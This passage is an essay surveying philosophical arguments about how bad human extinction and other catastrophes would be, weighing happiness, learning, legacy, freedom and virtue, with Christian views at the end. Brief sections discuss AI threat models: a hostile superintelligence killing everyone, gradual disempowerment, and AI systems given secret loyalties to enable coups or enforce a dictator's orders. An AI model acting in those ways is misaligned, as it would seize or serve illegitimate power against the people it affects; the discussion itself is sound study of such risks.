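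Suffering-focused views give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness, and the strength of that priority can determine whether the future has positive or negative value. Suppose the future will contain 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. Its value is 90 if the two have equal weight, zero if suffering has ten times the weight, and −100 if suffering has twenty times the weight. On the strongest views, no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering, so even a nearly perfect future could be worse than none. The philosopher Simon Knutsson calls an empty world the best possible one, though he would not call it good.

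On the total view, enough happiness can outweigh any suffering, so a vast number of lives that are barely worth living could compensate for billions of lives of pure agony. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has some reason to give suffering extra weight. But the strongest suffering-focused view implies that it could be better if trillions of happy people never lived than if they lived and one person was tortured. Many people will find both conclusions hard to believe and will end up somewhere between the two views.

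Other doubts about the future concern facts, particularly facts about animals. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that there are three to four times as many farmed land animals as humans, about 13 times as many farmed fish, and 10,000 times as many wild vertebrates. They think that factory-farmed animals probably have bad lives on average, and that many small wild animals live briefly and die painfully. Their rough model assumes that humanity settles space much as it is now and takes its animals along. The future comes out good if each creature's welfare is weighted by its number of neurons, but bad if it is weighted by the square root of that number. The square root gives small animals much more weight, because a creature with a millionth of a human's neurons counts a thousandth as much as a human instead of a millionth. Nobody knows which weighting is right, if either is.

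Brauner and Grosse-Holz nevertheless conclude that the future is probably good in expectation. They argue that future people will tend to want things that we would also value on reflection, or that we are neutral about, and are very unlikely to want exactly what we think is bad. Since future people will also have much more power to get what they want, good outcomes should be more common than bad ones. The argument is weakest for harm that people cause without wanting it. They acknowledge that factory farming exists because people like meat, not because they want animals to suffer.

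Anthis (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, is more pessimistic. He lists arguments on both sides, such as humanity's record of progress and its record of cruelty, and gives each a subjective weight. He is particularly worried about future digital minds, which could be very numerous and have no political power. When he combined his own and others' weights by different methods, the total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40% and weakly positive 30%, but almost never highly positive. These percentages show how often different ways of adding up guesses gave each result, not how likely the future is to be bad, and Anthis warns readers not to put much trust in them. He concludes that people who care about the long-term future should put more effort into making it worth living in.

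One could also conclude that nobody knows whether the long-term future will be good or bad. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, collects evidence that forecasts in many fields become unreliable within a few decades at most, while estimates of the value of the future often cover millions of years. It argues that someone completely ignorant should consider good and bad futures equally likely. The two then cancel out, so the expected value of the long-term future is zero, and preventing extinction is worth roughly as much as saving the people it would have killed.

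It is questionable to infer an exact balance from ignorance. Someone who has no idea whether the future will be good might instead refuse to give any probability. And if Brauner and Grosse-Holz are even slightly right about what future people will want, the balance tips towards good futures, and a slight tilt could matter a great deal when the numbers are so large. On this argument, though, someone can accept the total view and still arrive at the same loss as someone with a person-affecting view, because both would count the eight billion people alive today and very little else.

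### Why these thinkers still oppose a violent extinction

We shouldn't expect people with these views to welcome a nuclear war. Benatar argues against starting new lives, and he accepts extinction only if it happens through people not having children. Killing people who already exist would violate their interest in going on living. He even allows that it might be right to create some new people during a gradual extinction, because the last generation could otherwise be very miserable.

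Someone who only wants to minimise suffering is in a more difficult position. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart objected that such a person ought to destroy the world painlessly if they could, since this would prevent all later suffering. They could avoid this conclusion by accepting a rule against killing, but there are also practical reasons not to want a catastrophe, even without such a rule. No likely catastrophe would be painless, and most would leave survivors in a worse world. Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that if humanity died out, an uncontrolled AI or another civilisation might settle space instead and cause more suffering than humans would have. They also note that many ways of reducing extinction risk promote peace and cooperation, which help prevent other terrible outcomes. They think these considerations make reducing extinction risk considerably more attractive to someone focused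 on suffering.

### The entry for person A

A values the happiness and longevity of their own family. Suppose it consists of A, A's partner, two children and A's mother. Without a catastrophe, A and the partner would each live another 40 years, the children another 70 each, and the mother another 15, which makes 235 years in all. (A might raise these figures if they expect AI to lengthen lives.) If the family runs the same risk as everyone else, A's expected losses in each outcome are as follows:

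| Outcome | Years lost, out of 235 | Other loss of happiness |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe kills 10% of people | About 24 | Grief and hardship |
| A catastrophe kills 80% | 188 | Severe for any survivors |
| A catastrophe kills 99% | About 233 | Severe for any survivors |
| A catastrophe kills everyone | 235 | Fear and pain before death |
| Nobody can have any more children | Few, if any | Disappointment, despair and a hard old age |
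| A permanent world dictatorship that kills nobody | None | Possibly large, for the rest of their lives |
| Being Extinct, apart from the deaths | None | None |

Deaths would tend to cluster within families, but this does not change the expected number of years. Grandchildren who are never born do not count for A, but the sadness of A's children would count if they wanted a family and could not have one.

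Extinction is therefore the worst outcome for A in years lost, but it is only about two years worse than a catastrophe that kills 99% of people. An estimate of extinction risk alone would leave out most of the ways A's family could die, so A should look for the probability of any catastrophe that kills a large share of people. A also needs to look separately at outcomes such as a permanent dictatorship, which could make the family unhappy for decades without killing anyone.

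A must also avoid counting the same 235 years twice. If A wants a long life only for the happiness in it, the lost years should be counted only under happiness. A can test this by imagining an extra year in which the good and bad moments exactly cancel out. If A would not value such a year, longevity adds nothing to the loss already counted under happiness.

Suppose instead that A would give up two months of ordinary life to have that neutral year. Then a year of being alive is in itself worth about a fifth as much to A as the happiness in an ordinary year. If the happiness in an ordinary year counts as one unit, extinction would cost A 235 units of happiness and 47 of longevity, or 282 in total. Counting the full 235 under both values would give 470, which is too high by two thirds.

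## Learning and legacy

A's losses all fall on people who are already alive, but most of B's do not, because only people who outlive B can add to what humanity knows and carry on B's work. If everyone else died the day after B's peaceful death, B's life would be no shorter, but B's hopes for learning and legacy would fail.

### What a catastrophe would do to learning

Someone who values learning may mean what they learn themselves, what humanity already knows, or the answers that nobody has found yet.

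A person's own learning stops when they die, so extinction would be no worse for B's learning than a fatal car accident. A collapse of civilisation could be almost as bad even if B survived, because B would learn a lot about growing food but probably not much about whatever B had hoped to study.

Humanity's knowledge is partly in books and computers and partly in people's memories and skills. Extinction would leave many books intact for a while, but nobody would know what was in them. After a collapse, survivors could read the books, but they might lose skills that people pass on mainly by working together, such as making computer chips. They would also need enough spare food for some people to study.

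Extinction would leave the open questions unanswered for good, whereas a collapse followed by recovery would only delay the answers. If recovery took 1,000 years and humanity would otherwise have kept learning for a million, the delay would be 0.1% of that time. But recovery might be much slower. Knutzen (2023) points out in *Unfinished Business* that our species is about 300,000 years old, began farming roughly 12,000 years ago and has had modern science for only a few hundred years. People lived without the kind of inquiry B values for most of their history, and survivors of a collapse could again go without it for a long time.

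| | Extinction | Collapse, then recovery | Collapse without recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's own learning | Ends | Ends, or shrinks to what survival requires | Ends, or shrinks to what survival requires |
| What humanity knows | Nobody knows it any more | Survivors lose part of it and later relearn it | Survivors lose most of it or cannot use it |
| Open questions | Nobody ever answers them | People answer them later | People never answer most of them |

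### Unfinished business

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett did not think the happiness of possible people gives anyone a reason to create them. In *On maximizing happiness* (1978), he nevertheless hoped humanity would continue, because it had begun "long-term endeavours that aren't yet complete" and it would be a shame to stop. He treated this as a personal preference that nobody else had to share.

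Knutzen tries to turn Bennett's preference into an argument. Some projects that people share across generations have a goal. Science, for example, aims at a systematic understanding of nature. If the goal is worth reaching, getting closer to it is good, and extinction is bad because it prevents this. Knutzen calls the value of getting closer to such a goal progress-value, and contrasts it with perpetuation-value, the value of keeping a good thing going. He assumes that art has only perpetuation-value. People can want art to continue, but it makes little sense to want it completed.

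The goal has to be worth reaching, since having started a pointless project is no reason to complete it. Knutzen also excludes moral goals such as feeding everyone. These goals give us reasons to treat people well if they exist, but no reason for there to be people, since extinction would also end hunger.

B can use one of Knutzen's examples to test whether they value progress separately from happiness. Humanity could last a long time with little cultural progress, or a shorter time but reach its full potential. People are equally well off on average in both futures, so the longer one contains more total well-being. Anyone tempted by the shorter one cares about something besides total well-being.

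The loss of progress is also limited, because humanity can complete science only once, whereas on the total view the loss of happiness keeps growing with the number of people who might have lived. B can therefore regard extinction as a very great loss without having to say that it is thousands of times worse than the deaths of everyone alive.

The drawback is that extinction would not be bad in this way if humanity had completed its projects or had never begun any. Knutzen accepts this because extinction may be bad for other reasons. Masny (2025), in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, thinks Knutzen concedes too much. On the philosopher Susan Wolf's account, a person's life gets its meaning from active engagement in worthwhile projects they care about, and someone with no such projects has a reason to find some. If the same is true of humanity, then even if it had never taken up science,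 it would have a reason to survive so that it could begin. If it had completed science, it could still make art or work to keep slavery from returning.

B therefore needs to decide whether they value the answers or the search. If B values only the answers, extinction would be no loss once people had found them all, but if B values the search, having nothing left to discover would itself be a loss.

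### Whether anyone has to regret it

One objection is that nobody would be left after extinction to regret the unfinished work. Torres mentions this as a possible reason for the equivalence view: humanity's absence harms nobody if nobody is around to suffer from it.

Knutzen raises a similar worry himself. Forming a chain of lights that would look beautiful from space would be pointless if nobody ever saw the pattern and the participants got nothing out of it. A long series of discoveries may be just as pointless unless it makes somebody's life better. Knutzen replies that scientists, unlike the people holding the lights, pursue something worth having and find meaning in doing so. He adds that to insist that only well-being matters is to assume that his view is false.

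This is enough for B but gives A no reason to change their mind. B wants people to find things out, and extinction would defeat that wish even if no one were left to feel disappointed. Similarly, a parent who wants their children to do well after the parent's death isn't hoping for a feeling of their own. But someone who thinks every loss must be a loss to somebody should count this loss as zero.

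### Scheffler's two scenarios

*The Afterlife* (Scheffler, 2012) presents the best-known argument that the value of our own lives depends on having successors. Scheffler uses "afterlife" to mean only that other people go on living after we die.

In Scheffler's doomsday scenario, you will live a normal lifespan, but you know that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. Scheffler thinks few people would be indifferent to this, which suggests that people care about things they will never experience. He also doubts that they would weigh the end of all joy against the end of all torture to decide whether the news was good on balance. He thinks they would be dismayed, partly because valuing something normally involves wanting it to last.

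He then asks which activities people would still find worthwhile. Cancer researchers would have much less reason to work, because a cure may be decades away and could benefit people only briefly. Many people would lose interest in political reform or in having children, and perhaps in writing books. Yet researchers work cheerfully now even though they expect to die before anyone finds a cure, so the prospect of their own deaths does not make the work seem pointless in the way that the prospect of everyone else's would. Scheffler concludes that in some respects the survival of other people matters more to us than our own.

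The dismay might only be about loved ones dying early. To rule this out, Scheffler takes a second scenario from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no one has been born for 25 years. Everyone alive can live out a normal life, but no one will come after them. Scheffler expects apathy and despair would spread and people would lose confidence in the value of many things they do, perhaps even reading novels or eating good food. He calls a modest version of this prediction the afterlife conjecture.

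If the conjecture is right, it is rather surprising. Everyone now alive will die anyway, and world leaders don't treat that as a crisis. The infertile world differs only in that strangers who would have been born later never exist.

Scheffler considers two other reasons people might despair: the news upset their expectations, or nobody would look after the last generation in old age. He doubts that either is enough to explain the despair. He thinks people who had always known they were the last generation would lack confidence from the start, and that robot carers would not cheer them up.

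He allows, however, that relief from severe pain would matter as much as ever, and that friendship probably would too. People also seem to need humanity's future to be long but not endless, since most aren't troubled by the thought that humanity will end in the very distant future. In the film *Annie Hall*, a boy refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding, and the joke works because the end is billions of years away.

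### Whether despair would be a mistake

Scheffler's evidence is a novel and his own guesses, and he admits that such speculation has no special authority. The survey by Coleman and colleagues found concern about lost human progress, which fits his view, but it did not show that anyone would stop going to work.

Even if people would despair, they might be wrong to. Scheffler distinguishes the claim that our activities would matter less to us from the claim that they would really be less valuable. He imagines a drug that makes people in the infertile world falsely believe that there will be future generations. He thinks most people would not expect the drug to make their work worthwhile again, so they must believe that its value depends on whether future generations will actually exist. He leaves open whether they are right. He is fairly confident that cancer research would lose value, but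 less so about purely intellectual work, such as a study of Bulgarian military history.

Timmerman argues in *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad* that much of the despair would be a mistake. He describes an artist, Alice, who is carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. It will melt by dawn, nobody may photograph it and the visitors will not discuss it with anyone else. While carving, she learns that humanity has become infertile. The same people will still see the sculpture and enjoy it just as much, so Timmerman cannot see why it should now be worth less, though he accepts that reasonable people may disagree. He also thinks most people's projects are mainly for the benefit of those already alive, and that people could replace the projects they lost with more of this kind. He thinks it could still be appropriate to lament the end of humanity, even if that end made nobody's life worse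 overall.

The ice sculpture example is persuasive for things people do for one another in the present, but it gives little support to B, because a legacy has to come later.

Scheffler's argument involves two losses that B should count separately. The first is the despair, which belongs under happiness, where A would count it too. The second is that B's work, if it gets some of its value from what later people do with it, would turn out to have been worth less than B believed, even if B never found out.

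### Memory, debts to the past and humanity itself

For some people, a legacy mainly means being remembered. Scheffler suggests that if our friends outlive us, the future seems less like a gathering of strangers and more like a party we had to leave early. Torres cites Günther Anders, a philosopher of the nuclear age, who thought that extinction would inflict a "second death" on everyone who had already died, after which it would be as if they had never lived. This is an exaggeration, since their lives would still have happened, but extinction would defeat the hope of anyone who had wanted later people to remember them.

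People who hope that others will continue their work may also owe something to earlier people who had the same hope. Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argued in 2020 that we have obligations to the past that count against letting humanity die out. According to Knutzen, such arguments appeal either to gratitude for what past people sacrificed or to a duty to make their sacrifices worthwhile. These arguments don't depend on the interests of future people, so even someone who gives those interests no weight could accept them.

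Knutzen is sceptical of such arguments, with good reason. Many people made sacrifices for their own children or country, not for humanity in the distant future, and the people they wanted to help may already have benefited. The debt would also be strange, because no generation could ever finish repaying it. And anyone who agrees with Epicurus about death will doubt that we can still do anything for the dead.

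Johann Frick argues in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017) that humanity is valuable for its own sake, and that this gives us a reason to want it to survive. Someone who values a great painting wants it preserved but need not want as many paintings as possible. Likewise, Frick can want humanity to last without wanting there to be as many happy people as possible. Knutzen lists him among the philosophers who deny that the goodness of possible lives is a reason to create them. Frick's view also differs from the unfinished-business argument, because a humanity that had stopped learning could still be worth preserving.

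The difficult step in the argument is from valuing something to wanting it to last. Alice's visitors can value her sculpture without wishing that it would never melt. Scheffler thinks such cases are very special, but humanity could be one of them, particularly if it came to a peaceful end after a very long time. Anyone who agrees with Frick should list humanity's survival as a separate value, since neither learning nor legacy covers it.

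### AI systems as heirs

If nuclear war or a pathogen killed everyone, nobody would be left to continue human learning or read B's notes, and any computers left running would stop when the power failed. AI systems might continue that learning if they could already run power stations and factories without help. An AI that caused our extinction would presumably be able to keep running without us, so B has to ask whether it could also continue what B values.

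For such systems to continue humanity's learning, the following would have to be true:

1. They can maintain themselves without people.
2. They go on investigating the questions B cares about.
3. They understand the answers in whatever sense B thinks is necessary, which may require consciousness.
4. B does not need the learners to be human.

Even a hostile AI might partly meet the second condition. Torres imagines a superintelligence that invents a new field of physics, uses it to kill everyone and then harvests the atoms in their bodies for its own goals. Knowledge is useful for many goals, but this AI might well stop investigating once more knowledge stopped being useful to it. Knutzen's chain of lights is relevant again to the third condition. If nobody is conscious of the discoveries, they may be worth no more than a pattern that nobody sees.

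A legacy is harder to pass on, because the AI would have to preserve B's work and treat it as something to continue. Most goals would give an AI some reason to study physics, but very few would give it a reason to finish B's novel.

Some philosophers would count AI systems as successors. Torres quotes Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who use "human" to include any descendants, even non-biological ones, with at least comparable moral status. This definition leaves open whether a particular AI would meet either condition. Torres objects to creating artificial descendants to replace us.

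Scheffler is somewhere in between. He does not discuss AI, but in a note he asks whether a new species of nonhuman persons would restore our confidence if humans were about to disappear. He thinks such a species might be some consolation, depending on what it was like and how its history related to ours. He doubts it would seem as good as our own survival, partly because people would not feel they had a place in its future.

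Scheffler also asks whether what matters to us is the survival of human beings, of persons, or of anyone who shares our values and would continue our traditions. If shared values are what matter to B, an AI that had them would be a better heir than humans who did not. But an AI that had just killed everyone would be unlikely to share B's values. AI systems that people had built to continue their work, and that survived an extinction they did not cause, would be much more promising heirs.

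### The entry for person B

B stops learning at death, so B can measure this learning in years, as A does. The table shows what happens to B's other hopes. In the last column, B cares only about being remembered for a generation or two.

| Outcome | Humanity's future learning | Later people carry on B's work | People remember B for a generation or two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe kills 10% of people | Short delay | Probably | Almost certainly |
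| It kills 99%, and civilisation recovers | Delay | Uncertain | Perhaps |
| It kills 99%, and civilisation never recovers | Nearly all lost | Probably not | Perhaps |
| It kills everyone | All lost | No | No |
| Nobody can have any more children | Lost after the last generation | Only until the last generation dies | Mostly |
| A permanent world dictatorship that kills nobody | Depends on what the regime allows | Depends on what the regime allows | Probably |
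| An AI kills everyone and goes on investigating | From none to all lost, depending on the four conditions | Probably not | No |

A catastrophe that killed 99% of people was almost as bad as extinction for A, but how bad it is for B's hopes about learning depends on whether the survivors recover. If there is a 25% chance that they never do, and the only loss if they do is the 0.1% from delay, the expected loss is about 25% of humanity's future learning, a quarter of the loss from extinction. B therefore needs the probability of a collapse without recovery as well as the probability of extinction.

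B also has to avoid counting a scientific legacy twice. Suppose B is a chemist, and a rival's work leads to the discovery that B's work would have led to. If B would not mind, then B values the discovery itself, which is already counted in the first column. Knutzen thinks it would be strangely narcissistic to care mostly about one's own small contribution. B may still care about it, but only that extra concern belongs under legacy.

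The loss is much smaller if B only wants people to remember them for a generation or two. Suppose 50 people would do so. If a catastrophe killed 99% of people at random, the chance that at least one of the 50 survived would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. If nobody could have more children, today's children could still remember B for decades after B's death. If B expects to live another 40 years and wants to be remembered for 50 years after that, human extinction 300 years from now would be no loss to B under this value. Even if everyone died tomorrow, the loss to B's legacy would be no greater than if only those 50 people had died.

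## Freedom and virtue

Extinction would defeat C's hope for free people in later generations, just as it would defeat B's hopes for learning. But humanity could also lose nearly all its freedom while everyone stayed alive, under a tyranny that nobody could remove or in a world that people no longer controlled, so C has to consider these outcomes too.

### Tyranny that lasts

In "The totalitarian threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether a totalitarian government could last indefinitely. Totalitarian governments try to remake human behaviour through an official ideology, a single party, police terror and control of the media, the army and the economy. In the twentieth century they killed over 100 million civilians, but the main ones did not last very long. The Nazis ruled for less than thirteen years, and the Soviet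 Union and China became much less brutal after Stalin and Mao died.

Caplan thinks the world was partly lucky. It took foreign armies to remove the Nazis. Stalin and Mao were secure even while millions starved, and reform came later, when conditions were comparatively good. It came because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. They had lost faith in the system, largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can shut out the rest of the world, as North Korea does, but then it stops learning from other countries and may fall so far behind that they can overthrow it.

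A totalitarian world government would have no free neighbours to envy or fall behind. 80,000 Hours, in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, notes that war, resistance and failed successions have typically brought totalitarian states down, and a world state would have no foreign wars to lose. Technology might also solve the problem of succession. Caplan suggests that brain scans or genetic tests could keep sceptics out of the party, and that longer lifespans could keep a dictator in office. He thinks better surveillance of the public would make less difference, because the real threat to these regimes came from sceptics near the top.

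Such a regime might not need to be violent. Caplan points out that drugs or genetic engineering could produce a docile population that wanted to do what the government asked. These people would be free in the sense of doing what they want, but they would have almost no freedom to question what they want and choose differently. C needs to decide which kind of freedom matters before judging how bad such a future would be.

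In a post for Econlib (2008), Caplan repeats his estimate of a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He admits that this involves guesswork, and 80,000 Hours puts the risk much lower. Even if he is right, such a government might not be permanent. If humanity would otherwise have 10,000 more years of freedom with a steady population, a thousand-year tyranny would destroy a tenth of that freedom. A tyranny that never ended could destroy nearly all of it, so for C, how long a tyranny would last matters as well as how likely it is.

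### Losing control to AI

People could lose control of their future even if no dictator or hostile AI takes it from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to run. In the US, about 60% of GDP pays for labour, and consumers account for around 70% of spending. States need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which has given even autocrats a reason to educate their people and keep them reasonably content.

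If AI could do nearly all of this work, people could lose their influence in stages:

1. Firms replace workers with AI, because those that don't will lose business to those that do.
2. People earn less and therefore spend less, so firms have less reason to make what people want.
3. Governments raise most of their money from AI profits and have less reason to listen to citizens.
4. Companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder to reverse any of this.

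Culture could change in a similar way. Ideologies have so far needed human followers, so those that destroyed their followers tended to disappear. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI systems could sustain such an ideology however much it harmed people.

Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably on investments or state payments but have less and less say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, energy and other necessities, and may eventually die out. Relative disempowerment might suit A's family very well. How bad it is for C depends on whether C values personal choice or collective self-government. A wealthy resident of a well-run colony may be free to choose a career, a religion and friends, but have no vote on the laws.

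*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios like those in *Gradual Disempowerment* assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose their influence. This assumption is questionable, because people losing their jobs would still have votes for a time, and unrest could slow the technology down. Kulveit and colleagues reply that anyone who resists replacing people with AI will lose out to those who don't. This helps explain why one firm or country might give in, but it is a weaker explanation of why all governments would fail to act together. Still, they don't need to show that failure is certain, and they say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

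AI could also help a small group seize power quickly. Coup leaders have always needed soldiers and officials to obey them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this need in several ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. Someone at an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that the army later used. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that was much better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and designing weapons.

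In 2008, Caplan considered a similar possibility, Bostrom's suggestion that a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might let one country subjugate the rest. Caplan thought modern communications made it highly implausible that a country could keep such a breakthrough to itself for long enough. This is a reasonable objection to the idea of seizing power through exclusive access, but secret loyalties would not require a monopoly. An AI that kept enforcing a dictator's orders after his death would also solve the problem of succession, and Caplan would then have much less reason to expect tyrannies to soften.

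### Surveillance as protection

Preventing extinction might require people to give up some freedom. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but humanity might eventually draw a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. An example would be a nuclear weapon that anyone could make from simple household materials. Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and acting together.

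A modern black ball might be a way for one person to make a pathogen that kills billions. Punishing the culprit afterwards would be useless, so governments would have to prevent every attempt, which could mean watching nearly everyone. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a liberal critique of Bostrom's hypothesis, accuses him of offering a "one-size-fits-all antidote". A commenter on the critique replies that this is unfair, because Bostrom discusses the drawbacks and would agree that totalitarianism is an enormous risk in itself. The commenter quotes him as saying that the hypothesis gives a reason for comprehensive surveillance and global governance, with a strength roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

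Robert Wright suggests that it is better to give up sovereignty over your freezer, which international inspectors might search for anthrax, than over your life. Caplan calls this best-case thinking because it assumes that the inspectors would only ever look for anthrax. A democratic world government could turn totalitarian, leaving no free country to compare it with or to provide a safety valve. Caplan also thinks that fear of a grave danger makes totalitarianism more likely, because it persuades large movements that great sacrifices are necessary.

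A totalitarian government might not even be good at preventing catastrophes. People under such governments are afraid to report bad news, and Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. But Stalin developed nuclear weapons very quickly once he made them a priority. So a tyranny may be bad at noticing dangers but good at dealing with those it takes seriously.

If Caplan is right about why tyrannies end, global governance threatens freedom more than surveillance does. Comparison with free countries weakened totalitarian regimes in the past. That comparison would still be possible if free countries monitored their own laboratories and inspected one another's, but not if a single world police force did the same monitoring.

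A simple example illustrates how C could weigh these risks. Suppose a surveillance scheme would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but would last 50 years and take away 10% of everyone's freedom. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Someone who cared only about their freedom should refuse the scheme, because it would mean a certain loss of 10% to avoid at most a 1% chance of losing everything.

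C also counts later generations. If humanity would otherwise have 10,000 more years at its present size, the scheme would remove only 0.05% of all future freedom and save about 1%. But a permanent tyranny would destroy nearly as much freedom as extinction, so C should accept the scheme only if it adds less than about 0.95 percentage points to the chance of one. If C thinks that oppression is bad in itself, so that a permanent tyranny would be twice as bad as extinction, the limit falls to about half that. Whether people could end the scheme therefore matters much more to C than how unpleasant it would be while it lasted.

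### Civilisational virtue

Toby Ord suggests in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity as a whole can have virtues, which he calls civilisational virtues, and vices, much as a company can be honest. Humanity is imprudent if it doesn't take risks to its survival seriously enough, and impatient if each generation puts its own interests far above those of later ones. It lacks self-discipline if it recognises that its future matters but neglects it anyway. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *How can we save the world?* (2021), Ord said that humanity's power had grown exponentially, but its wisdom had grown haltingly, if at all.

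A civilisation can have these vices whether or not a catastrophe happens. If the leaders in the Cuban missile crisis recklessly risked everyone's lives, avoiding war by luck did not make them prudent. An asteroid that nobody could have foreseen or stopped might kill everyone without any vice on humanity's part. So if civilisational virtue matters for its own sake, humanity may already be falling short. Extinction would make this permanent, because humanity could no longer grow wiser.

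C honours virtue in their own conduct, and humanity's imprudence doesn't automatically make C imprudent. Ord's idea can influence C only if C feels partly responsible for what humanity does, as some citizens feel ashamed of what their government does.

### The only moral agents

Extinction might also leave the universe without anyone capable of virtue. Torres cites Ord's argument that if we are alone in the universe, humans may be the only ones who will ever make choices based on right and wrong. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued that humans are the only creatures we know of that can take moral responsibility for their actions. He called us "the foothold for a moral universe in the physical world" and concluded that people must not act in ways that destroy the future possibility of such life.

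It isn't obvious why a universe without moral agents would be worse. It would contain neither kindness nor cruelty. Honesty is valuable among people who could lie to one another, but it would be odd to create people just so that some could be honest. For a similar reason, Knutzen set aside moral goals such as feeding everyone. One reply is that moral agents can prevent harm that nobody is to blame for, such as animals dying of disease. But this would show only that moral agents are useful, and only if they did more good than harm. Anyone who agrees with Jonas that the existence of moral agents is valuable in itself should list it as a separate value to promote, since honouring virtue doesn't include it.

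### Whether honouring a value gives a reason to act

Jonas's imperative forbids certain acts, so it suits someone who honours values rather than promoting them. But it doesn't clearly require anyone to stop others from destroying the future.

A president who orders a nuclear strike, a biologist who makes a pathogen more contagious, or an executive whose company builds AI that it may not be able to control could expose billions of people to a risk of death without their consent. Ordinary duties not to kill or endanger people forbid this when the risk is serious. Someone can accept those duties without believing that a world without humans would be bad or that future generations matter.

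People who build dangerous technology sometimes say that somebody less careful would build it if they didn't. This may be true, and it could justify the work to someone whose aim is to promote safety. Someone who honours a duty to avoid endangering others would need a different justification, such as good evidence that their own work was safe.

If a nuclear war killed everyone, a schoolteacher who had nothing to do with weapons or AI would not have killed anybody. For this reason, *Existential risk as common cause* exempts people who honour values, unless preventing extinction is itself a duty or falls under another one, such as care for others. Preventing extinction probably does fall under care for others, because a caring person would want to help if billions of people were in danger. But a caring person can choose whom to help, and a teacher who volunteers at a hospice instead is no less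 caring.

In a footnote, Leech mentions the philosopher Theron Pummer's stronger claim that any "minimally plausible" ethics of honouring must include some promotion. Leech doubts that such an ethics could include promotion without becoming a disguised form of rule utilitarianism, which judges rules by how much good they do.

Pummer seems to be right. Suppose the teacher could prevent otherwise certain extinction by pressing a button on the way to work. An ethics that gives the teacher no reason to press it is hard to believe. Leech's worry seems unnecessary, because a person can accept a duty to rescue people without thinking that every other duty depends on its results. But a reason to press a button that requires no sacrifice is not a reason to change careers. The reason to press the button may also come entirely from the eight billion lives at stake, in which case virtue and future generations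 add nothing.

### A Christian argument

Religious people may have reasons beyond secular values to consider existential catastrophe bad. Riedener (2021), in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, draws three from the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas. He focuses on cases in which humanity destroys itself and no other intelligence replaces it.

1. Aquinas thought that people could learn God's plan for them from their natural inclinations, which include having and raising children. Individuals may remain celibate, but humanity as a whole has a duty to continue. Destroying ourselves would be a complete and irreversible failure to fulfil it.
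2. For Aquinas the gravest sin is pride, which includes claiming powers that belong to God, such as deciding who lives and dies. If our own inventions killed us, we would have overestimated our mastery of them and prevented an enormous number of lives.
3. Humans are the only physical creatures that bear God's image. Without them, creation would lose its most valuable part.

Riedener illustrates the last point with a lizard enjoying the sun. A world containing only this lizard differs from one full of flourishing people in degree for a standard utilitarian, but in kind for Aquinas. The loss of God's image also doesn't grow with the number of people who might have lived, so a Thomist can think extinction uniquely bad without relying on Sagan's estimate of 500 trillion future people.

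Many Christians reject Aquinas's views on contraception, homosexuality and animals. Riedener thinks they can still accept the general ideas behind his three reasons. Non-religious people could accept versions of them too, if they believe that humanity has a role to fulfil, limits to respect and a special value.

Some believers will answer that the end of the world is in God's hands. After the flood, God promised that water would never again destroy all life, and perhaps He would not let creatures made in His image die out. Riedener replies that the Bible also describes the nations gathering for war just before the earth disappears. In any case, Christians who believe that God governs everything still stop at red lights and check their brakes, because trust in God may comfort them but does not excuse carelessness. Other Christians look for positive reasons to act. *A Theologian's Response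 to Anthropogenic Existential Risk*, by a Catholic author, expresses the hope that Christianity can give people a sense of moral connection to their descendants and motivate the sacrifices needed to protect them.

A commenter on Leech's post argued more moderately that God may act in addition to what humans do, so perhaps a Christian should worry somewhat less than an atheist. Riedener thinks such partial trust is unstable, and that God's existence calls either for full caution or for none. But partial trust seems coherent. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance that God would step in to prevent extinction could reduce their estimate of the risk by 30% and still take the remaining risk seriously. The comparison with driving is also imperfect, because nobody could have learned from experience whether God would allow extinction, as everyone has with road accidents.

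Riedener regards reducing the risk as part of the duty not to do harm, which is much stricter than the duty of charity. Christians may favor those close to them when they give, but killing someone is just as wrong if the victim dies in a thousand years. People also can't make up for endangering humanity by giving to the poor. The duty limits how they may reduce the risk, since a Thomist must not kill, lie or steal even for that purpose.

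Riedener applies a test from Aquinas to those who create the risk. People may accept a harm that they foresee but don't intend only if the good they are aiming at is proportionate to the harm and they have no less harmful way to achieve it. A driver who speeds through a crossing to get to a meeting on time fails this test, even though he doesn't want to hit anyone. A company that skipped safety checks on a dangerous AI to release it a month earlier would fail it too.

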